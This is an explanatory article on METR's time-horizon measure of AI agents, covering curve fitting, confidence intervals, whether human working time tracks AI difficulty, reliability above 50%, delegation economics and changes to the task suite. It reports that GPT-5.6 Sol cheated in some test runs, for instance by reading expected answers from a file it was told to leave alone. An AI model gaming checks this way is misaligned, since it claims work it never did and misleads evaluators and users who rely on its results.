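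The December figures also contain a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its software had penalized large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too flat. The penalty had generally made the 80% horizons too short, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A corrected curve for Opus 4.5 would be somewhat steeper than the one in the table but would still decline gradually.

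### Resampling for the error range

METR would have got a different horizon from a different but equally sensible selection of tasks. To estimate how different, it uses a bootstrap, drawing new samples from the data it already has. It draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs on those tasks. The same item can be drawn more than once, so one sample may include a hard task twice and another may leave it out. METR draws 10,000 samples this way and fits a new curve to each, which gives a new horizon. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these horizons.

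The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR insists that readers take these limits seriously, and its January note says its author had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The upper limit is especially far from the estimate because the suite had few long tasks. After METR enlarged the suite, its estimate changed only slightly, to 320 minutes, but the interval narrowed to between about 3 and 12 hours.

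*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, counts only 14 tasks in the original suite that take between one and four hours. The Decoder mistakenly gave 14 as the size of the whole test, which would make even these intervals look too narrow. METR fits the curve to the whole suite, but the few tasks near the horizon strongly affect where it crosses 50%.

Comparisons between agents are somewhat more certain than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because an unusually hard selection of tasks lowers every agent's horizon. Even so, METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The intervals also leave out error in the task lengths. METR treats every length as exact when it fits the curve, even those based on a few people's times or an expert's estimate.

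## Whether human working time measures difficulty for AI

For task length to rank AI agents, the tasks that take people longer must also be harder for AI. This is true of METR's own suite, at least on average. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares the logarithm of the human time for each task with the average success rate of all the models that attempted it. The R² of the fitted line is 0.83 in the paper's graph and about 0.80 in its text, which means that human time accounts for around four fifths of the variation in average success. The correlation is about −0.9, which is strong for a single number that includes nothing about what a task involves.

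The wide range of task lengths strengthens the correlation between human time and agent success, just as age predicts height well across a whole school but poorly within one class. METR's tasks take humans from one second to 30 hours, and one would expect an agent to be better at picking out a file name than at a day's engineering. The tasks under a minute also come from a separate collection of single-step tasks, and success rates drop abruptly where that collection ends, so part of the correlation may come from a change in the kind of task.

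Different models tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between their results. This suggests that tasks have something like a common difficulty for AI, but a task's length, meaning how long it takes a person, captures only part of it. METR runs an agent several times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if length alone determined the chance of success and the runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so whether an agent can do a particular task depends heavily on things other than length.

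### Why longer tasks should be harder

Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent gets every step right 99% of the time and can't undo a mistake, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes does better, so success on long tasks also depends on the ability to recover.

METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs to see why they failed. In 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, even though its failures came from harder tasks. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. METR cites better recovery from errors as one of the main reasons time horizons have grown.

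One explanation is that tasks are hard for an AI because they offer many chances to fail, and human working time is a proxy for the number of chances. It is a poor proxy when people spend most of their time on something that is easy for an AI, such as reading, or when a task contains one short step that the AI can't do at all.

### Difficulty and sheer volume

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that human time depends on too many things to serve as a scale of difficulty. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, but the time they need to answer a question depends on how much reasoning it takes, how well they know the subject and what tools they have.

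Marcus and Davis thought that someone could put together two reasonable collections of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking humans an average of 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would score 50% on both. METR's figure of 4 minutes for GPT-4 would then be arbitrary. Marcus and Davis also asked where songwriting would go on the scale, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years.

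METR's rule against work that people can trivially split excludes the word-counting example. It doesn't exclude tasks where a person has to work through a lot of material in order but an AI can take it in almost at once.

METR accepts the more general point that a horizon depends on the field, the selection of tasks, and the skill and knowledge of the people it timed, and that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. But an unusually easy selection lengthens every model's horizon, so METR trusts the trend more than any single figure. Marcus and Davis thought the graph was also useless for predictions. Their argument is stronger against the 4-minute figure than against the comparison between GPT-4 and its successors, because METR tested all these models on the same tasks.

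Marcus and Davis's two collections were hypothetical, but METR has found real cases where human time is a poor measure of difficulty for AI. One was Video-MME, a set of questions about videos of different lengths. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video tasks and questioned whether the time horizon was a sound measure for them. A likely reason is that people spend most of their time watching the video, while the question may concern a single scene. A longer video adds human time without making the question much harder.

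SWE-Lancer is a more puzzling case because it consists of software work, where the premise should hold best. It contains about 1,400 freelance jobs from the website Upwork, for which clients paid over $1 million in total. OpenAI found that the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR had expected price to be a decent proxy for engineers' hours, and its January note describes the missing correlation as still unexplained. This is weaker evidence than the video result because it uses price rather than working time. Clients may pay extra for urgent work or rare skills, or misjudge how long a job will take.

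The broadest evidence against using human working time to measure difficulty for AI comes from Mertens and colleagues, who used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time predicted AI success poorly across these tasks. METR's strong correlation has therefore been shown only for its own task suite, and anyone who builds a similar scale for another kind of work has to check whether the relationship holds there.

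### Whose working time counts

METR's contractors are new to the project, and people who know it can be much faster. In a small experiment with issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes.

Agents did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would suggest, but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. That makes sense because an agent, like the contractors, usually starts without knowing the project.

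Dividing by a fixed number wouldn't convert contractor times into maintainer times, because the ratio between them varies by task. Suppose one repair takes a contractor five hours and a maintainer one hour, while another takes a contractor nine hours and a maintainer half an hour. The second repair counts as harder when measured by contractor time but easier when measured by maintainer time.

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, a blog post by tuesdaybornwhale, argues that METR measures the wrong thing. Most software developers work on code they know, so anyone who wants to predict when AI will automate their jobs should compare AI with people who know the code. METR answers that it designs its tasks to need little background knowledge, which reduces the disadvantage of contractors who lack it. tuesdaybornwhale replies that this makes the tasks less like real work, in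 which people benefit from knowing the project.

This is a good objection to claims about replacing employees, but it weakens the premise about difficulty less, because contractor time appears to track AI difficulty better than employee time does. It also affects how the labels should be read. A "day-level" agent on METR's scale can do work that takes a capable newcomer a day, but an employee of several years might finish the same work in a morning.

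Witkin objects to the sample, which he calls exceedingly small and biased toward METR's peers. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It also acknowledges that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Each task typically has only about four attempts, so one unusually quick or slow person can noticeably change its length.

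### How far off the human times could be

For the original suite, METR's contractors made 558 attempts at tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench and succeeded in 286, or about half. METR used only the successes to estimate task lengths, although a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but concedes that treating failures as evidence of longer tasks would increase the measured lengths.

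In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data and found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. METR had expected an increase. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. The exact figures need checking because this is one person's unreviewed work and AI wrote practically all of the code.

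ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, as might occur if METR's contractors were all unusually slow or fast. That would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Someone assigning levels could therefore put the same agent on a different level by timing different people.

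Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If people need half as long for every task as METR estimates, every horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that affects short and long tasks differently can change the trend.

METR's own paper probably contains an example of such an error. METR also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs, using annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would need after a few hours with the code. For the easiest bugs, these estimates were well below the time METR's contractors took. This probably made weaker models' horizons too short, so that later progress looked too fast. On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's main suite.

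ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar problem in the main suite. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the measured lengths of those tasks would be too short, and recent progress would look slower than it was. METR's January note reports a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no recorded human times, so if METR consistently misjudged their lengths, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

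Another reanalysis shows how much an AI's time horizon can depend on the human testers. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's testers. Those testers failed so often on long tasks that the horizon can be enormous. A related post was titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. When the author assumed that people with better incentives would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this definition fell to 35.9 minutes. METR's fixed 50% threshold avoids swings this large, but it still relies on times from the same poorly motivated people.

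### Equal ratios of time and equal steps of ability

Even with perfect human times, people could misread METR's graph, which gives every tenfold increase in the horizon the same height. Equal ratios of time aren't equal steps of ability, because of the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. In their model, an agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, on short and long tasks alike. Other increases of a similar ratio make a much larger difference.

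METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had considered what would happen if a task's difficulty for AI could differ from the time it takes humans. METR was unsure but thought it relatively unlikely that the results would fall outside its confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside those intervals for some AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs in the data, their method and the simpler ones give nearly the same curves, so the flat stretch affects estimates of past progress more than the figures for current agents.

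Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score that isn't in hours. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's published horizons, the match was almost perfect (R² of 0.996) and closer than the match with their own model's horizons. They suggest that METR may have been estimating this general ability without intending to. If so, METR's graph is a good record of which models are better at its tasks, but a less reliable measure of that ability in hours.

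Converting human working time into difficulty becomes more doubtful for longer tasks. The suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed ends at 30 hours, and they see no reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that point. This matters more now that Kinniment and colleagues have tested agents on far longer tasks. A small improvement could turn a day-level agent into a week-level one if difficulty barely rises between a day and a week, but if it rises steeply, agents could improve for years and remain at day-level.

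Gregory Lewis, whose critique Nguyen and Fithian cite, doubts that any measure can show how large a difference in AI capability is. On a temperature scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Exam scores, by contrast, put students in a plausible order but don't show how far apart they are in knowledge. A student who improves from 80% to 90% may have learned far more, or far less, than one who improves from 40% to 50%. Lewis thinks all the usual measures of AI have this weakness.

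He suspects that time horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a task tends to multiply as the task gets harder. An AI that improves steadily would then complete exponentially longer tasks. He also observes that METR's horizons closely follow the plain share of tasks a model passes, doubling with roughly every six percentage points. The same progress would look much more gradual on a graph of those shares, and he sees no way to decide whether that graph or the graph of horizons shows the true rate.

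Treating hours as a direct measure of capability also leads to odd results. The 7-hour gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was only about 5 hours. Lewis concedes that this example may be unfair because the estimates for these models are very uncertain, but there are similar examples among earlier models.

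Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a defender of the measure could argue that twice the horizon might mean twice the economic value, even if it doesn't mean twice the ability. Lewis thinks this argument helps only a little, because an agent that can do eight-hour tasks can't necessarily do a day's work.

His argument mostly doesn't change the order of agents, so time horizons can still be used to rank them. An agent with a 40-hour horizon is probably better at METR's kind of task than one with an 8-hour horizon, but it isn't necessarily five times as capable.

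## What a 50% success rate says about dependable work

An agent called "day-level" because it has a 50% horizon of eight hours fails half the time at tasks of that length, though the label suggests that a company can give it a day's work and expect it to finish. METR uses "reliability" as a technical term for any success rate, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* refers to tasks that agents complete "with 50% reliability". In everyday use, "reliable" implies a much higher success rate.

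### Why METR uses 50%

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains that METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. The reason is visible in the logistic curve. If h is the 50% horizon and β the slope, the horizon at a success rate p is

t = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

At a 50% success rate, the logarithm is zero, so the horizon is h regardless of the slope. At any other success rate, an error in the slope causes an error in the horizon, and the effect grows with the distance from 50%.

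METR found that the choice of success rate hardly affects the trend. In its original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR expects horizons at even higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

That expectation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If every model has the same slope, horizons at all success rates grow at the same pace. METR found that a single shared slope predicts unseen results better than a separate slope for each model, which supports the assumption between 50% and 80%, but no measurements support it at 99%. Some evidence from real work also goes against it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

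Marcus made reliability his main objection in May 2026, when the result for Claude Mythos Preview drew attention. He wrote that a graph based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". Some people thought Mythos had "broken" the graph by solving nearly every task METR could set it. Marcus replied that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if the required success rate were 80%, and more if it were 95%.

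The 50% figure alone doesn't show whether an agent can do tasks of that length dependably. It is some evidence about shorter tasks, because an agent with a long 50% horizon usually does better on those too than agents with shorter horizons. A buyer needs to know how much shorter the tasks have to be for the agent to do them dependably.

### From 50% to 99%

Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer among the strongest models, but it is a useful example because its two reported horizons are so far apart. The Decoder gave them as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds.

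Ord proposed a simpler model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice and be credited with two days. The chance of success is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

so the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, measured in human working time. The 80% horizon is 0.32h and the 99% horizon is about h/69.

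| Success rate | Opus 4.5 on METR's logistic curve | Opus 4.5 on Ord's constant-rate model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

Ord's model looked plausible when he proposed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Given the noise in the data, that is close to the 0.32 his model predicts. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is only 0.09.

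In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had persuaded him by fitting a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change with task length. The rate is constant when k is 1, but Hamilton's estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and every model was significantly below 1. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better still.

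METR's logistic curve fits the data better than the constant-rate model, but that isn't enough reason to trust its 99% horizon of seven seconds. The Weibull curve fits almost as well, and Ord reports that its 99% horizon is only one twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

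Small errors in the 80% horizon also become large errors in the 99% horizon. On the logistic curve, doubling the 80% horizon while keeping the 50% horizon fixed makes the 99% horizon ten times as long. A doubling is realistic, since the choice of curve alone changed Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by about a factor of two. For Opus 4.5, it would raise the 99% horizon from seven seconds to more than a minute. METR's tasks of a few seconds are only single steps, so a 99% horizon in that range would provide little information about work anyone might delegate.

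Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that even METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, an easier task can raise that rate by at most 20 percentage points, but a very hard one can lower it by 80. The agent's average on randomly chosen tasks of the same length is therefore below 80%. Allowing for this, Moss put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes instead of METR's 15.

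Thomas Kwa and Alex Barry, who work on the measure at METR, replied that they fit the curve to all the tasks, easy and hard, so it already reflects much of this variation. Moss conceded that he had misdescribed METR's method but still didn't think it was equivalent to his own. Barry had built a model that also averages over easy and hard tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figures were so low partly because Moss had included tasks whose lengths were only estimates.

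Errors in recorded task lengths may exaggerate how much an agent's time horizon drops when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. If METR records a one-hour task as a ten-minute one, an agent that fails it appears unreliable at short tasks. METR tried a rough correction for such errors on Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by 9% to 1 hour 16 minutes. This reduced the ratio between them from about ten to six, but METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

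### What measuring 99% would take

METR says it can't fit a 99% horizon without a much larger and better suite, with around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. It would need that many because an agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row, so even a perfect score would only just support a claim of 99% reliability. If each band covered one doubling, the range from one minute to 17 hours would require about 3,000 tasks, compared with 228 in METR's enlarged suite.

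The tasks must also be diverse, because 300 similar ones could all leave out whatever makes the agent fail in real use. The share of faulty tasks must be well below 1%. If 2% had broken scoring programs or unfair instructions, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

People might not meet this standard either. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half, according to Ord's reading of METR's graph. Some of them failed for reasons unrelated to ability, so this isn't a fair estimate of what professionals can do at work. METR also mentions research suggesting that people fail at even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Employers get dependable work from fallible people partly by having someone check it, and they can do the same with agents.

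### Which half succeeds

An agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the others. GPT-5 falls between these two cases. It always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5's overall success rate was about 50% on tasks that take people around two hours, but it always solved a third of them. A user who could identify that third could safely hand those tasks over, even though they are far longer than any 99% horizon calculated from the curve. The curve averages over tasks that the user may be able to tell apart.

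"Always" means only that GPT-5 passed every one of the few runs METR gave it on a task. An agent with an 89% chance of passing each run would pass six in a row about half the time, so GPT-5 may be less reliable on some of these tasks than its perfect record suggests.

An agent that succeeds at a task once tends to succeed at it again. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of its runs. On average, that length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for an agent, and its 80% horizon were a fifth of its 50% horizon, requiring four successes would shorten the horizon about sevenfold.

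A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce the falling failure rate that Hamilton found, even if the rate is constant within each task. Agents would soon fail at the hard tasks, so the successes at longer lengths would come increasingly from the easy ones, and the average failure rate would fall with task length. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Hamilton's finding alone therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes safer the further it gets into a job, or that a manager could stop watching after the first few hours.

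Zhao proved that METR's logistic curve can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however accurately METR measures the curve. He then used METR's repeated runs to test whether the rate rises or falls, and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the original data, the results pointed away from a constant or falling rate. In the enlarged suite, that result disappeared when he used only tasks with recorded human times. His conclusions also depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. So there is little reason to trust an agent more because it has already worked for six hours.

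Users can sometimes learn from experience which tasks are safe to delegate, such as a monthly report that an agent has prepared correctly many times. Asking the agent whether it will succeed is less helpful. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that recent models' stated confidence has moved closer to their actual accuracy, but their ability to tell which tasks they will solve has stagnated. An agent that solves half its tasks and always puts its chances at 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help users decide which tasks to delegate.

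A past success may also depend on how the user worded the request. *New Paper*, a post summarizing the study *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, describes tests on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. Researchers ran each task five times with paraphrased instructions and introduced faults into the agents' tools. They found that reliability had improved only modestly over 18 months, while accuracy had improved substantially. Agents often failed on repeated attempts at tasks they could solve. These results suggest less consistency than METR's data do, though the tasks are different.

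### Handing over an eight-hour task

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends largely on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an employee eight hours. Assume that only the employee's time counts, that giving instructions takes none, and that a check always reveals whether the work is right. If it is wrong, the employee discards it and does the whole task.

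If checking takes 30 minutes, the employee spends an average of 4.5 hours, because half the time they must also do the eight-hour task themselves. Delegating therefore saves 3.5 hours on average. If checking takes six hours, the average rises to ten hours, so delegating wastes two. In general, delegating saves an average of 8p − c hours, where p is the chance of success and c is the checking time in hours.

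| Agent's success rate | Average result with a 30-minute check | Average result with a six-hour check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Saves 3.5 hours | Loses 2 hours |
| 80% | Saves 5.9 hours | Saves 0.4 hours |
| 99% | Saves 7.4 hours | Saves 1.9 hours |

A program that has to pass an existing set of tests may need only a short check, while an analysis of a company's legal risks may take nearly as long to verify as to write. Delegation is worthwhile at any success rate above about 6% if the check takes 30 minutes, but only above 75% if it takes six hours.

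The employee could also skip the check. At a 50% success rate, this is better than doing the task by hand only if an undetected failure takes less than 16 hours to fix. At 99%, the limit is 800 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work. High reliability matters most when nobody checks the work, and METR says that some critical tasks whose results are hard to verify need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating.

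Retrying failed tasks helps less than the 50% figure suggests. If each check takes 30 minutes and attempts are independent, a second try would cut the average time from 4.5 hours to 2.75. But if the tasks divide into thirds, as they did for GPT-5, the agent always succeeds on one third, never succeeds on another, and has mixed results on the last. Assuming a 50% chance on the mixed third, most failures come from tasks the agent can never do, so a second try succeeds only one time in six and the average falls only to about 4.1 hours.

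Knowing which tasks are safe to delegate is most useful when checking is slow. Nine eight-hour tasks, three from each third, would take the employee 72 hours by hand. Delegating all nine with six-hour checks would take 90 hours on average. If the employee could identify the three that the agent always solves, they could delegate those without a check and do the other six by hand in 48 hours, even though the agent's overall success rate would still be 50%.

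These figures leave out some effects that could change the result in either direction. A failed attempt may contain work the employee can reuse, which would make delegation more attractive. But METR expects agents with longer horizons to fail in more complex ways that take more human labour to fix. An agent that needs half as many interventions may therefore save less than half the time people spend on them.

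## How the task suite changes the result

If a time horizon is a property of the agent and not just of the test, another equally sensible set of tasks should give about the same number. METR has changed its own task suite twice, which provides a partial check.

| Suite | Tasks | Long tasks | Human times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, March 2025 | 170 | 14 of 8 hours or more | Measured for 149, estimated for 21 |
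| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | 31 of 8 hours or more | Measured for about 71%, estimated for 29% |
| Second generation, November 2026 | Adds more open-ended tasks | Adds tasks far longer than those in the original | Press accounts describe the lengths of the added tasks as estimates |

The suite has become better at testing strong agents, but the human completion times it relies on have become less reliable. Long tasks are expensive to time. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its contractors, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses, and about half would fail if past success rates held.

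### The same models on a new suite

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new horizons for models that METR had already tested on the original tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 9 minutes | 4 minutes | Down by more than half |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes | Up 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | Up 11% |

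GPT-5 gained more than an hour although OpenAI hadn't changed the model. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to new software for running the tests.

The new value for Opus 4.5 is well inside its old confidence interval, so the change should not be surprising. But METR computes that interval by resampling the tasks already in the suite, so it doesn't account for any kind of work the suite leaves out.

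The new suite also changed the estimated rate of progress, which is usually more stable than the horizons themselves. GPT-5 came out 21 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. On the original suite, the horizon grew about 15-fold between the two models, doubling roughly every five months. On version 1.1, it grew more than 50-fold, doubling in a little under four months. This pair exaggerates the effect because the new suite lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, but the overall estimate of growth also rose. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about the update, interprets the new figures as tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold under METR's old seven-month doubling time.

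METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so any graph that runs from 2019 to recent models combines results from two task suites.

Changes to the analysis can matter as much as changes to the tasks. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, in February 2026. On 3 March, it corrected its curve-fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. A policy that used the first figure would have needed revision within two weeks.

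These shifts are too small to confuse GPT-4 with Opus 4.5 but large enough to put the same model on either side of a level boundary, even though they came from one organisation revising its own tasks and analysis.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. These tasks were enough to measure models with horizons of an hour or two, because those models failed many of them.

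Version 1.1 has only five tasks that take people 16 hours or more. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent either always solves a given task or never does, and that it solves three of these five. Its success rate is 60%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, so the agent might fail most tasks of this length or solve nearly all of them. The shorter tasks help fit the curve, but they can be used to extend it past 16 hours only if difficulty keeps rising at the same rate.

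This is why METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The lower bound is still useful because it places Mythos Preview ahead of earlier models. But agents with 20-hour and 100-hour horizons might have received the same label, even though any scale that separates days from weeks would put them on different levels.

The task suite had more room to measure agents at higher success rates, as Marcus argued at the time. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, well within the range that version 1.1 covers. The 80% horizon may therefore have been the better way to compare the strongest agents for a while, although it depends more on the shape of the curve and on faulty tasks.

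Others tried to get past the ceiling by using different tests. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a gain of about five points on the index. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, did something similar with Anthropic's internal index and estimated that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This kind of estimate doesn't require any 40-hour tasks, but it assumes that the relationship seen among weaker models also holds for stronger ones, where nobody has checked it.

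Cotra doubted in March that her colleagues at METR could create new software tasks fast enough to keep up with agents until the end of the year. She also pointed to projects outside the suite that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler or porting a large game. Agents had done these imperfectly, but better than their measured horizons suggested. The projects are unusually well specified, because a compiler either translates a program correctly or it doesn't. A different choice of tasks could have made the agents of early 2026 look stronger than they do in METR's figures, not only weaker.

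### How cheating is counted

The task suite includes its scoring rules, which can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

Those figures equal about a day and a half, almost nine days, and more than a month and a half of working time. The same model could therefore be called day-level, week-level or month-level. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress.

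A tester can do three things with a run in which the agent cheated, for instance by reading the expected answers from a file it was supposed to leave alone:

- Count it as a failure, because the agent didn't do the task. This may understate what the agent can do, since it might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had been closed.
- Count it as a success, because the agent reached the pass mark. This credits it with work it never did, although finding the shortcut may itself have taken skill.
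- Leave it out. This is fair only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the runs that remain are too easy.

The first rule makes the most sense for a company deciding whether to delegate work, because a program that passes its tests without doing the job is useless to the company and may do harm. But the lowest figure may be falsely reassuring to someone worried about what an agent could achieve if it tried. METR didn't consider the figures robust, and the two higher ones are also far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so they are partly extrapolations from the fitted curve.

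This problem probably affects strong agents most, because a handful of long tasks determine where their curve crosses 50%. If an agent cheats on those tasks, the result can depend on how the tester scores those runs. Cheating on a few short tasks hardly changes the horizon of an agent that passes them anyway.

### Why gradable tasks are unusual

METR needs tasks that a person with no background in the project can do, that a program can score, and that dozens of agents can repeat from the same starting point. These requirements make the test fair, but they also exclude much of what people do at work. Witkin quotes the five differences from real tasks that METR's researchers listed in their original paper:

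- A program scores the result, so there is less room for open-ended work and value judgements.
- The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt.
- The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

The earlier example of moving customer records to a new database illustrates these differences. In a test, the agent would get a copy of the old database and a program that compares the new records with the correct ones. If it deleted a table, it could restore the copy. At the company, customers would keep changing their addresses during the move, the billing team would have to agree on a date, and deleting a table might lose the company a day of orders. An engineer might need eight hours for either version, so both would count as eight-hour tasks.

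Lee adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, that goals shift as people work, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. It is hard to write a scoring program for tasks like that.

Gradable tasks are also the easiest to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to success, so success must be quick and inexpensive to recognise. A program that can score an agent in a test can usually reward it in training too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to verify. It didn't find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, and suggests that recent training hasn't focused on that set-up.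 It also warns that the benchmark had only about a year of earlier data, too little to rule out a speed-up.

A task has to be easy to score to get into METR's suite, and that also makes it a natural target for developers. Agents may therefore be improving faster on METR's tasks than on other work of the same length, even if no developer trains on the tasks themselves. A long horizon is weaker evidence of what agents can do in kinds of work that are harder to score.

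### What METR found about messier tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers defined 16 "messiness factors", such as whether the agent has to manage a limited resource or act in a changing environment. They gave each task that takes people a minute or longer one point for every factor it had. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

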